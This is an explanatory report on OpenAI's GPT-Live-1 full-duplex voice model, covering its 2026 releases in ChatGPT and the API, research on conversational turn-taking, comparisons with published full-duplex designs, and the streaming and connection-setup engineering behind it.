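# GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's full-duplex voice model

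## What OpenAI released and what came before it

GPT-Live-1 is a voice model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It is full duplex, which means it takes in the user's audio and produces speech at the same time, without fixed turns. When a question needs a web search, longer reasoning or an action in another program, GPT-Live-1 passes the task to a second model and keeps talking until the result comes back. According to *GPT-Live 1*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, the model accepts and produces both audio and text but cannot handle images or video. Its knowledge cutoff is July 31, 2025, so it can only get later information during the conversation.

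OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT users on July 8, 2026, along with a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. It released GPT-Live-1 to outside developers through its API on September 10.

An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another's and get results back. Someone who taps the Voice button in ChatGPT is using OpenAI's own product. Someone who phones a restaurant to book a table may be talking to the same model through the API, because the firm that runs the restaurant's phone line rents it from OpenAI by the minute. That firm has built a voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation and acts on the caller's behalf, here by finding a free table and entering the booking.

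Most voice agents contain a large language model, the kind of program that answers typed questions in ChatGPT. It reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word, and OpenAI charges for most of its language models by the million tokens. Two other programs let people talk to the model. Speech-to-text turns a recording into written words, and text-to-speech turns written words into sound. Each step adds delay, called latency, which people notice in conversation as the gap between the end of their sentence and the start of the reply.

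### One question through three kinds of system

Suppose a woman with a crying child beside her asks her phone, "Is the pharmacy on … King Street open on Sunday?" She pauses for a second, trying to remember the street.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the post that announced the new model, describes the old design as three models running in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The user has to wait for the system to detect that they have finished speaking, and then for all three models to run.

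Each handoff also loses information. The transcript contains little more than the words of her question, so the language model can't detect the hurry in her voice or the child. If the speech-to-text model mistakes King Street for Kim Street, the language model has no recording to check the name against, and she hears a fluent answer about the wrong pharmacy.

Developers who build a cascade also have to write the code that connects its models and handles callers who interrupt or change direction partway through. OpenAI's announcement for developers, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), includes a testimonial from Tony Stoyanov, the technology chief of a company that books medical appointments by voice. He says that replacing its cascade with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code and simplified the code base by 80%. OpenAI chose the testimonial for its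 own launch, so it doesn't show what a typical customer would save, but it gives some idea of how much code a cascade of three models can need.

The cascade's one real advantage was that its language model worked only in text, so OpenAI could replace it with a newer one at any time. This probably helps explain why the cascade lasted so long. In July 2026 ChatGPT's cascaded option, by then called Standard, could run on GPT-5.5 Instant, a current text model.

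Advanced Voice Mode, which NeuronFeed dates to the summer of 2024, was a turn-based voice model. One model took in audio and produced audio, so the woman's tone of voice could now reach the part of the system that composed the answer. This also removed two of the handoffs and their delay. But the model still had to wait for her to stop talking, which it judged by silence. It could treat her one-second pause after "on" as the end of the question and start answering half a sentence. Background noise could have the same effect. A designer can make the system wait longer before replying, but that delays every reply, even to people who never pause.

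Merging everything into one model had another drawback. The model that processed the speech also had to answer the question, and OpenAI updated it more slowly than its text models. In his blog post *Introducing GPT‑Live*, Willison (2026) observed that the voice mode in the ChatGPT app had run on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. People could therefore type to a much newer model than the one they spoke to in Advanced Voice Mode.

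OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 processes incoming audio continuously while it generates its own, and that many times per second it can choose to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can therefore respond without first determining that the woman's turn has ended. When she stops to remember the street, it can stay quiet or murmur "mhmm". Answering her question requires a web search, and at launch GPT-Live-1 passed such work to GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) gave this routing to the company's best text models as much prominence as the more natural sound. The routing restores the cascade's old advantage, since OpenAI can replace the text model without retraining the voice model.

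The voice model still hands the woman's question to another model, and she still has to wait for the search. In the meantime, the voice model keeps the conversation going, and it will hear her if she adds "the one by the station". It handles remarks that need no outside help by itself, whereas in the cascade even a "hello" went through all three stages.

Long pauses or nearby speech may still cause the new model to respond too early, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. The page also says that the model suits one-on-one conversation and may answer when people in the room are talking to each other.

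### July: ChatGPT

In July, OpenAI released the models worldwide in ChatGPT on iPhones, Android phones and the web. GPT-Live-1 became the default voice model on the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans, and GPT-Live-1 mini became the default on the free plan. Users could set how long the second model should think (Instant, Medium or High) and choose among nine voices remastered from the previous version.

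OpenAI tuned the models for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT but did not name those languages in the announcement. It said users might hear a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some other languages.

Neither model could work with live video or a shared screen, so OpenAI kept Advanced and Standard available for people who needed those features. Thurrott (2026) noted that the new voice also could not yet use connected apps and plugins, the add-ons that let ChatGPT read a user's calendar or email.

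OpenAI began rolling out the new ChatGPT Voice to company and university accounts on July 23, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* notes. The same day, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that it had come to the desktop app, where people could ask the computer aloud to carry out tasks.

From September 9, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the voice model could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, through the same controls as typed chat. OpenAI also removed the separate Instant, Medium and High settings that day. It added plugins on September 23.

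### September: the developer release

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, its full-duplex voice model, in ChatGPT on July 8, nine weeks before it announced the API version on September 10. During those weeks, developers using the API still had a turn-based voice model, GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the API, has an entry for that model, an improvement on earlier turn-based ones, dated July 6. The September announcement mentions that GPT-Live-1 came to ChatGPT first, and it compares the model with GPT-Realtime-2.1.

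Developers have choices that ChatGPT users do not. Most importantly, they can use a model from another company or an agent built in-house as the second model, which in ChatGPT is always one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI suggests Luna, one of its cheaper text models, for high-volume jobs such as scheduling, and Astra for customer problems that require more reasoning. Developers can also set the agent's tone, pace and style through written instructions.

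OpenAI also added voices in a wider range of accents, dialects and languages. On October 16 it added nine more, in German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, and a tool that creates a new voice from a written description.

GPT-Live-1 can run on ordinary phone lines. By September, Yelp, the business-review company, was using it in a product that answers restaurants' calls and takes reservations and food orders. Since November 2, any organization with API access has also been able to use GPT-Live-1 to place calls.

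GPT-Live-1 doesn't work in turns, but it can still signal to the developer's software when a turn seems to have ended. Voice software has long been built around explicit turns, so this signal spares developers from rebuilding all of it at once. Developers also get transcripts of the user's speech and the text of the model's replies, for a similar reason. The September changelog entry mentions only the full-size model, not the mini.

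### GPT-Live-1.1 and the end of the older voices

On October 15 OpenAI began replacing GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT with GPT-Live-1.1, and the mini with a lighter version of 1.1 called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. According to the release note, accents are more natural across languages and the short phrases used to tell a user that a search is under way are more varied, but the note includes no measurements of either. OpenAI also added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and an English voice named Bubbie. The company evidently considers 1.1 different enough to need its own safety report, since its *Deployment safety* index includes a system card for the model.

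The model a user hears depends on their plan and the date. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, started with the full-size model in July and moved to the mini in September. The hours below are daily limits.

| Plan | July 8 | September 9 | Late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, limited use |
| Go | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini, 3 hours | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, 3 hours |
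| Plus | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1, 3 hours | GPT-Live-1.1, 3 hours |
| Pro ($100 a month) | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1, 15 hours | GPT-Live-1.1, 15 hours |
| Pro ($200 a month) | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1, unlimited | GPT-Live-1.1, unlimited |

Developers waited about five weeks for the new version. *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, dates its API release to November 19. *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives November 20 in Beijing time. The dates are consistent, because the second report was published at 6:40 a.m. in Beijing, when it was still the afternoon of November 19 in California.

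According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1.1 recognizes letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. The first improvement matters a good deal for voice agents, because getting one letter wrong in a caller's booking code may bring up somebody else's booking or none at all.

Through the autumn, ChatGPT's settings offered all three generations of voice system, as Live, Advanced and Standard. On November 10 OpenAI announced that it would retire Advanced and Standard on December 11, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026), a Japanese news report of November 30, still gave that date. People who have chosen either option will move to Live automatically, and their earlier voice conversations will stay in their history, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

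OpenAI had tried to drop Standard once before. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the company planned to switch it off on September 9, but reversed the decision on September 10 after many complaints. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said at the time that Standard was special to many people.

This time OpenAI cites usage to justify the retirement. In its notice, published in *റിലീസ് കുറിപ്പുകൾ*, the Malayalam edition of its release notes, the company says that voice use has nearly doubled since July and that almost everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live. The second figure is weak evidence of preference, because GPT-Live has been the default since launch and most people never change a default. The growth is stronger evidence, though over the same months OpenAI also brought voice to the desktop app and workplace accounts and connected it to plugins,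 any of which would have increased use. OpenAI also says it is working on deeper and more detailed answers in GPT-Live, better continuity between conversations and more personalization. These may well be what people who stayed with the older voices would miss.

The retirement has exceptions. InternetUA reports that some corporate customers will switch later, including those under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Advanced, which is turn-based, will also keep handling live video and screen sharing after December 11, until GPT-Live can do so. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, found no timeframe for that.

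## How a model can listen while it speaks

The term full duplex comes from telephone engineering. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article about GPT-Live in the newsletter The Batch, explains that a telephone carries both voices at once, while a walkie-talkie carries one at a time. A voice system is full duplex if it keeps processing the user's audio while it speaks, and if what the user says can change its output at any moment. A system that records the user during a reply and processes the recording afterwards is not full duplex.

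*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research lab Kyutai, describes the same idea from the output side. Its full-duplex model always listens and always generates audio, either speech or silence. To stay quiet, the model has to generate silence at every step, just as it generates speech.

A system can stream audio without being full duplex. Streaming means sending sound in small pieces as soon as it exists, instead of as one finished recording. OpenAI's turn-based models for developers also exchange audio this way. But OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such a model can't start on a reply until a turn detector has decided that the user's turn is over.

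A turn-based model can also let the user interrupt it, which looks like full duplex to the user. According to OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for the turn-based voice API, a speech detector by default cancels the model's reply as soon as it picks up speech, without any input from the model. In its basic mode, the detector relies on volume, so a friendly "mhmm" can stop the reply just as "no, wait" does.

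Even if all three models in an ordinary cascaded system ran instantly, the system would still have to decide that the user had finished before it could transcribe, answer and speak.

### How quickly people answer each other

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews the research and puts the typical gap at about 200 milliseconds. A study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, summarized in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, found a mean of 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers fastest at 7 and Danish speakers slowest at 469. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

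In laboratory experiments, people need 600 milliseconds or more to prepare a single word. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners usually start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, and predict when the turn will end. They also argue that people can't simply be reacting to silence, because that would take about 550 milliseconds, and 70 to 82% of replies in the conversations they reviewed came within 500. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognize that speech has stopped, since some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, and another 350 to choose between just two prepared answers.

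The contrast between 200 and 600 milliseconds is probably slightly oversimplified. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that naming a picture in a laboratory is unlike answering a friend, and that many of the fastest transitions lead into a backchannel or a filler word, which take little planning.

In the studies that Levinson and Torreira review, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers, and listeners notice this. A voice agent that takes a second to say "yes, we have a table" may therefore sound reluctant.

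### The trouble with waiting for silence

The woman who asked about the pharmacy on King Street paused for one second after "on". Suppose her phone runs a turn-based model whose detector ends a turn after 500 milliseconds of silence, the default in OpenAI's turn-based API, and that the model then needs 300 milliseconds to start speaking.

Half a second into her pause, the detector ends her turn and passes "Is the pharmacy on" to the model. At 0.8 seconds the model starts to answer. At 1 second she remembers the street and says "King Street" while the model is speaking. The detector picks up her voice and cancels the reply, and the system now has her question in two fragments.

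The developer can change the threshold, with these results:

| Silence threshold | Ends her turn in a 0.4-second pause? | Ends her turn in a 1-second pause? | Delay before the reply when she has really finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | Yes | Yes | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | No | Yes | 0.8 seconds |
| 1.2 seconds | No | No | 1.5 seconds |

A longer threshold stops the system from interrupting but slows every reply. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds, the delay is more than seven times the typical gap between human speakers.

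No setting fixes this, because the length of a silence is poor evidence that someone has finished speaking. In one large sample that Levinson and Torreira cite, pauses within one person's speech averaged about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. This is the opposite of the pattern a detector relies on when it treats longer silences as turn endings.

*Bad output when turn detection is not capturing complete thoughts*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes this problem when a developer used the turn-based API to get through automated phone menus. With the default 500-millisecond threshold, the model often responded after fragments such as "What is your?" Doubling the threshold reduced the problem but didn't end it. When a recorded voice asked for a date of birth and paused before giving an example, the model answered "Jan 1, 2025".

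OpenAI also offers a more sophisticated detector. Its *Voice activity detection (VAD)* guide describes a classifier that uses the user's words to estimate how likely they are to have finished, and waits longer when that seems unlikely. "Is the pharmacy on" is incomplete, so this detector would probably wait through the woman's pause. It still has to make one decision per turn before the model can begin. If it mistakes a finished sentence for an unfinished one, the user may wait up to four seconds on the default setting, or eight on the slowest.

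### Many small decisions

A full-duplex model replaces this single decision with a series of smaller ones. Several published models decide every 80 milliseconds whether to make a sound. At that rate, a model makes about twelve decisions during the woman's one-second pause, and each can draw on her words, her intonation and anything she said earlier. The model can therefore vary how long it waits. It should stay silent throughout the pause after "on", but it can start speaking within one or two intervals of "open on Sunday?" because no timer has to run out first.

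Mistakes also matter less. If the model wrongly stays silent, it can try again 80 milliseconds later. If it wrongly starts to speak, it can stop at the next step, perhaps before finishing a syllable.

A full-duplex model still has to guess whether the user has finished, and it does so about a dozen times in a one-second pause, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* goes too far when it concludes that full duplex makes this guess redundant. Suppose the model had a 5% chance of wrongly speaking at each step, independently of the others. It would stay quiet for all twelve steps with probability 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%, so it would interrupt nearly half of the user's one-second pauses. Real errors aren't independent, and the actual figure could be much better or worse. But a model that decides this often has to learn to be very reliable at each decision.

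OpenAI has disclosed fairly little about how GPT-Live-1 listens while it speaks. It says the model decides "many times per second", which could mean five times or fifty. Its developer announcement describes a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together. Uberti and Malkani say that OpenAI removed the turn detector from the audio path. Software on the server still sorts the conversation into messages for the chat history, but this doesn't delay the model's speech.

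In July, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* listed the model's size, architecture and training data among the details OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI has since published a knowledge cutoff and a price, but none of those three. Uberti and Malkani do mention the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a transformer doesn't have to reprocess everything it has already taken in. GPT-Live-1 therefore almost certainly contains a transformer, but this doesn't narrow down its architecture much, because nearly all large language models use that type of neural network.

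### How published models do it

Several research groups have published detailed full-duplex designs, each showing one way a model can listen while it speaks. It is not known whether GPT-Live-1 uses any of them.

Moshi, from 2024, was the first such language model to run in real time. It cuts time into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames a second, and keeps three parallel streams: the user's audio, its own audio and its own text. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper about a later speech model, gives a compact account of what happens in each frame:

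1. Mimi, a program that compresses sound, turns the user's latest 80 milliseconds of audio into eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of sound patterns. The first token also carries information about what the person is saying, and the others fill in the detail of the sound.
2. A large transformer reads all three streams up to the present and predicts the next piece of Moshi's own text.
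3. A smaller transformer takes the large one's output and predicts eight audio tokens for Moshi's own voice.
4. Mimi turns those eight tokens back into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the cycle starts again.

Nothing in this cycle marks the start or end of a turn. If the user and the model speak at once, both audio streams contain speech and the cycle continues unchanged. When the model should be quiet, it predicts the tokens for silence.

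Moshi's designers call the text stream an inner monologue. *TurnGuide* (2025) explains that each piece of text enters the stream when Moshi speaks the corresponding word, and empty padding tokens fill the other frames. While the woman hesitates over the street name, a model that works properly would output padding and silence. The text matters because speech models that predict only sound tend to ramble. Défossez and colleagues found that predicting each word just before its sound greatly improved the quality of what Moshi said.

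Moshi's developers started with a text model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and then trained it on audio. Most recordings mix all the speakers together, so they used software to work out who was speaking when and simulated separate streams. They then used Fisher, a collection of recorded phone conversations, to teach the model to handle two people talking freely. In theory Moshi can respond in 160 milliseconds, the length of two frames, but in practice it takes about 200, which is as fast as a person.

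Two details in OpenAI's documentation suggest that GPT-Live-1 may have a similar text stream. The API returns the text of the model's replies, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, mentions a special marker that the model generates when it needs help from the backend. Both fit a model that writes text alongside its audio, as Moshi does, but other designs could produce them too.

Moshi had one fixed voice and one role, that of a general assistant. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, makes both adjustable without altering the architecture. Before a conversation starts, the researchers feed a short voice sample into the model's own audio stream and a written role, such as an insurance agent with a name and a price list, into its text stream, while a steady tone fills the user's stream. The model then continues in that voice and role as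 if it had been using them already. Training took six hours on eight processors and used about 2,250 hours of artificial conversations, most of them customer service calls.

Their tests also show that a full-duplex model can still interrupt people when they pause. On recordings of real conversations in Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of conversational timing, Moshi started talking in 98% of the cases where the speaker had only paused. PersonaPlex did so in 66%. NVIDIA's publicly released version, which the team had also trained on 1,217 hours of Fisher phone calls, did so in 43%. The researchers also changed the artificial voices, so the phone calls may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the three models share one architecture and behave very differently, which suggests that good timing depends heavily on training.

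The old trade-off between speed and patience partly remains, too. The released PersonaPlex waited 0.17 seconds before replying, up from 0.07 in the earlier version. Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026), in *CounselPlex*, trained PersonaPlex further for counseling and added random pauses of up to five seconds to the training conversations. Their model cut in on only 21% of the pauses, but took almost a second to reply when the speaker had finished. They also brought back a half-second silence threshold, but only to decide when to update a short note about the person's main problem.

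A design from October 2026 departs further from Moshi. In *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026), also at NVIDIA, object that Moshi can't do extra processing on a hard question without falling silent, because it produces only one piece of text per audio frame, or 12.5 a second.

The Diffuplex model decides when to speak separately from what to say. Every 80 milliseconds, one process picks one of four states: keep listening, start speaking, keep speaking or yield the turn. When that process chooses to start speaking, a second process drafts up to 256 tokens of the reply at once and improves the whole draft in repeated passes, a method called diffusion. It finalizes the first eight tokens early and sends them to a text-to-speech program, so the user hears the beginning of the answer while the model is still revising the rest. If the first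 process yields the turn, the audio stops.

Diffuplex scored more than 20 points higher than earlier open full-duplex models on VoiceBench, a 100-point test of how well voice assistants answer, and its delays were similar. Because of the separation, though, the model composes a reply from what the user has said up to that moment, so a later remark can stop the reply but apparently can't change it partway through. Its four states also don't include a backchannel.

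### Four hard cases

For the reasons above, pauses for thought should be what full duplex handles best. But OpenAI's prompting guide includes an optional instruction to keep listening through these pauses, for developers who find in testing that the model reacts to them.

The sound "mhmm" is harder, because it can come while the model is speaking, and then it means "go on". A full-duplex model has to tell it apart from "wait", which may be just as short. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six full-duplex systems on both kinds of interjection, but did not test GPT-Live-1. MiniCPM-o kept talking through a listener's "mhmm" in 97.5% of cases, but when the listener broke in with a correction or a change of subject, it responded properly in only 5.4%, because it had mostly learned to keep talking. Only Google's Gemini Live did reasonably well on both, with 72% on the first and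 86% on the second.

Developers can describe in the prompt how the model should treat interruptions. In one sample prompt, OpenAI explains that a brief "mm-hmm" from the user means "keep going". OpenAI warns in its guide that GPT-Live-1 may keep speaking briefly after an interruption and that instructions don't precisely control when it stops.

Suppose the woman turns to her child and says, "Stop that, we're nearly there." The words reach the phone as clearly as her question did, and "stop that" could easily be an instruction to the model. A turn-based model would treat the remark as a turn and answer it. A full-duplex model can ignore it, but full duplex doesn't help much in recognizing that she is talking to someone else. The model has to work that out from her tone, the direction of her voice or the sense of the words. OpenAI invites people trying its demo to talk briefly to someone nearby,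 so it evidently expects the model to handle this, though its help page warns of lapses. For agents that listen in the background, OpenAI suggests including an instruction to respond only when someone addresses the agent directly.

The architectures differ most clearly when a user asks the model to stay silent. Unless the developer turns off automatic replies, OpenAI's turn-based API generates a response every time the detector ends a turn. A user who says "just listen for a minute" and then thinks aloud will get a reply at each long pause. For a full-duplex model, a minute of silence is a normal output, and OpenAI says GPT-Live will stay quiet when asked.

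When Tang and colleagues instructed six other systems to listen silently until the user had finished, success rates ranged from 7% to 91%. The best of them, Fun-Audio-Chat, did slightly better without the instruction, so it was silent by default rather than because it was told to be. Where silence is essential, OpenAI advises developers to enforce it by controlling audio playback in their own software rather than relying on the prompt.

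### Does natural timing need a full-duplex model?

The argument for a full-duplex model is that natural timing requires one. People answer within about 200 milliseconds, too quickly to notice a silence and then compose a reply, so a model with natural timing has to prepare its reply while the user is still talking. People also make sounds during each other's speech, so the model has to keep listening while it talks. A turn-based model can do neither, because it receives the user's words only after the user's turn has ended.

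A fast enough computer wouldn't need the 600 milliseconds that people take to prepare a word. It could wait for 150 milliseconds of silence, compose an answer in 50 and match the human average. But it would also interrupt people whenever they paused for longer than 150 milliseconds, which they do all the time. So the machine still has to judge whether a sentence is finished, to avoid interrupting rather than to gain time to prepare a reply.

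Estimates of how much people overlap vary. In 348 American phone conversations, Levinson and Torreira found both parties speaking at once 3.8% of the time, while Défossez and colleagues cite a figure of 10 to 20% of speaking time from other research. Overlaps in the phone calls were short but frequent. About 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, and 73% of a sample of 200 overlaps involved a backchannel or a word of agreement. A system that mishandles overlaps will therefore do so many times in a call.

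The weakest step is the last one, which infers that if a system listens while it talks, a single model must be doing both. *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) describes a cascaded system that is full duplex and has no turn detector. Its speech-to-text program runs continuously, and every 0.6 seconds it passes whatever it has transcribed to an ordinary language model, in slices the researchers call micro-turns. The language model answers with a slice of its own, which may contain words for the text-to-speech program or just a control token. The control tokens indicate that the user is still speaking, has finished, is interrupting, is thinking, or is making a backchannel that the system should ignore. If nobody has spoken, the language model receives a token for silence.

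For the pharmacy question, the language model would receive "Is the pharmacy on", then one or two silence tokens, and would respond to each with the token that means the user is still speaking. It can do this because it recognizes that the sentence is incomplete, which a silence detector cannot do. Yang and colleagues trained it to do this on 50,000 written dialogues and no recorded speech, in five hours on eight processors.

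The results suggest that a system doesn't need to be a single model to listen while it speaks. DuplexCascade wrongly started speaking in 22% of natural pauses, half the rate of the released PersonaPlex. It also scored 65 on VoiceBench, compared with 31 for PersonaPlex and 30 for Moshi, because it kept most of its text model's ability.

But DuplexCascade was slow, taking 1.7 seconds to reply when the speaker had really finished, about ten times as long as the released PersonaPlex. Yang and colleagues found that longer micro-turns of 1.2 seconds led to the best decisions but increased the delay, so they compromised on 0.6 seconds. This is a milder form of the silence threshold's trade-off. A second version, which could also produce backchannels, replied in 0.57 seconds but cut in on 46% of pauses. It picked its backchannels at random from prerecorded clips, and like any cascade that passes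 on only a transcript, it couldn't detect the hurry in the woman's voice.

A natural conversation partner has to keep listening while it talks, and DuplexCascade shows that a chain of three models can do that. A single model can still use tone of voice and work in much shorter steps, which make a reply within 200 milliseconds possible. In these tests, neither approach combined fast replies with few interruptions. PersonaPlex answered about as fast as a person but interrupted far too often, while DuplexCascade and CounselPlex interrupted less but took a second or more to reply.

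## The system that streams the audio

When a user sends a message to a text chatbot, a server runs the model and returns a reply. If the reply starts 300 milliseconds late, hardly anyone notices. The server can drop the conversation between messages, because the app can resend the history with the next request and a different server can answer it.

Audio flows to and from GPT-Live-1 continuously for the whole session, and a piece of speech that arrives 300 milliseconds late can leave a gap in the middle of a word. The system is also stateful, which means that a server has to keep the model's record of the call loaded from start to finish.

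In an August 2026 post on how OpenAI rebuilt its voice system in six months, Uberti and Malkani explain that the older, turn-based systems could tolerate some variation in when a recording arrived. A full-duplex model needs every frame, or short slice of sound, to arrive on schedule.

A developer who wants GPT-Live-1 to greet a caller first has to keep sending audio, including frames of silence, before the caller has said anything. OpenAI's developer guide, *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, also warns that sending a whole recording at once doesn't simulate a live microphone. The audio has to arrive at the speed someone would speak it.

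### A separate path for sound

OpenAI's engineers decided early to separate the audio from everything else. Sound travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own fast path, which never waits for web searches, tool use or other application work. If a search for a pharmacy's Sunday hours takes six seconds, the answer comes six seconds later, but the model's voice doesn't stutter in the meantime.

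The engineers also rewrote the software that moves the audio and runs the model, switching from Python to Go, a programming language that suits programs with many simultaneous connections. They report that the 95th-percentile delay in delivering frames then matched the old median, which means that only 5% of frames exceeded a delay that half of them used to exceed.

If a frame lasts 80 milliseconds, as in several published models, a minute of speech contains 750 frames. About 375 of them would have exceeded the old system's median delay before the rewrite, and about 38 after it. Uberti and Malkani don't give that delay in milliseconds, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement a listener would hear. Rewrites also tend to change more than the programming language, so the switch to Go may not explain all of the improvement.

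The audio travels over the internet using WebRTC, the open standard that browsers use for video calls. When a packet of data arrives late, WebRTC can stretch the sound it already has, so the user hears a slightly drawn-out vowel rather than a gap. It then plays the next sound a little faster to catch up. An app could also avoid gaps by holding half a second of audio in reserve, but every reply would start half a second later. OpenAI kept this reserve as small as it could.

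Developers can instead connect by WebSocket, a general-purpose link that carries the audio as text inside ordinary messages. Their software then has to handle buffering and playback. OpenAI recommends WebRTC even when both ends are servers.

### Starting a call in fewer round trips

WebRTC is slow to start. Before any sound can flow, the phone and the server must exchange messages over six round trips, according to *WebRTC Abridged Roundtrip Protocol (WARP)* (Uberti and Hancke, 2026). The paper notes that this delay mattered less when WebRTC mostly connected two people, because the setup could finish while the phone was still ringing. A server answers immediately, so the user notices the wait.

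The six round trips come from separate protocols stacked on top of each other, each with its own handshake. WARP, which Uberti of OpenAI and Hancke of Meta propose as a public standard, removes four of them with three changes:

- WebRTC's data channel, which carries text events such as transcripts alongside the sound, uses a protocol with its own defenses against hijacking. Inside WebRTC the connection already has encryption, so those defenses are redundant. A change called SNAP drops them and sends the remaining settings along with an earlier message, which saves two round trips.
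- The two sides normally find a working network path first and only then start to set up encryption. A change called SPED puts the first encryption message inside the message that tests the path, and saves one.
- A newer version of the encryption protocol needs one round trip where the old version needed two.

By Uberti and Hancke's count, WARP cuts the startup from six round trips to two, though Uberti and Malkani say it cuts them to one. The difference is the signaling exchange, in which the two sides first share their connection settings and which WARP leaves in place. OpenAI gets down to one by adding a separate technique called Instant Connect, which negotiates those settings before the user taps the button, without reserving server capacity. When the first packet of the call arrives, the server creates the session from the stored settings. The phone starts the ordinary signaling exchange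 at the same moment, so if the stored settings are out of date, it falls back on that exchange and loses no time.

To illustrate, suppose a round trip takes 80 milliseconds:

| Step | Ordinary WebRTC | With WARP | With WARP and Instant Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finding a network path (ICE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption (DTLS) | 2 | 0, combined with the step above | 0 |
| Data channel (SCTP) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
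| Total round trips | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Time until everything is ready | 480 ms | 160 ms | 80 ms |
| Time until sound can flow | 320 ms | 160 ms | 80 ms |

The full saving is 400 milliseconds, but the saving for sound alone is 240 milliseconds, because ordinary WebRTC can already carry sound after four round trips. People in conversation usually answer within 200 milliseconds, so either saving is long enough to notice, although it happens only once per call.

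WARP can save much more time on a poor connection. In one production deployment, which Uberti and Hancke don't name, it saved about four round trips at the median, as expected, but about twelve at the 95th percentile. They attribute the difference to lost packets. WARP sends fewer setup messages, so fewer can be lost. Under the current standards, the data channel's protocol waits one second before resending a lost setup message, which is more than twice the 480 milliseconds that the whole startup takes in the example above.

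Both ends of a call have to support WARP. OpenAI controls both ends in the ChatGPT app, but a developer whose customers call from a web page depends on the browser to support it. Uberti and Malkani say that the main WebRTC library and another, Pion, have already added support. But BlogGeek.me, a site about WebRTC, reported in August 2026 that SPED was still behind an experimental switch in Chrome and that Pion's work on it was still in progress. WARP is also some way from becoming a standard. In late November, the IETF's *Transport and Services Working Group (tsvwg)* page still listed WARP and SNAP as individual proposals that the group had not adopted.

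### How a long call survives

A transformer's key-value cache holds a set of intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Each set depends on all earlier tokens. In "Is the pharmacy on King Street open on Sunday?", the results the model stores for "open" reflect "pharmacy" and "King Street".

The cache makes it hard to shorten a conversation. A long call eventually has to be shortened because the model can take in only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. OpenAI's solution is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. But every stored result for the later part depended on the words the summary replaced, so the whole cache becomes useless. The model then has to process the shortened conversation from the beginning, which engineers call prefill. A chatbot can do this between messages, but in a phone call the user would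 hear the voice stop.

OpenAI avoids the gap by running two copies of the model for a while:

1. The original copy keeps listening and speaking, with its full context.
2. In the background, the system summarizes the older part of the conversation.
3. It starts a replacement copy and gives it the shortened conversation to process.
4. Both copies run in parallel until the replacement has caught up with the live call.
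5. The system switches the audio to the replacement and can shut the original down.

The same procedure lets OpenAI move a call to another server as demand rises and falls. The drawback is that one call briefly occupies two copies of the model.

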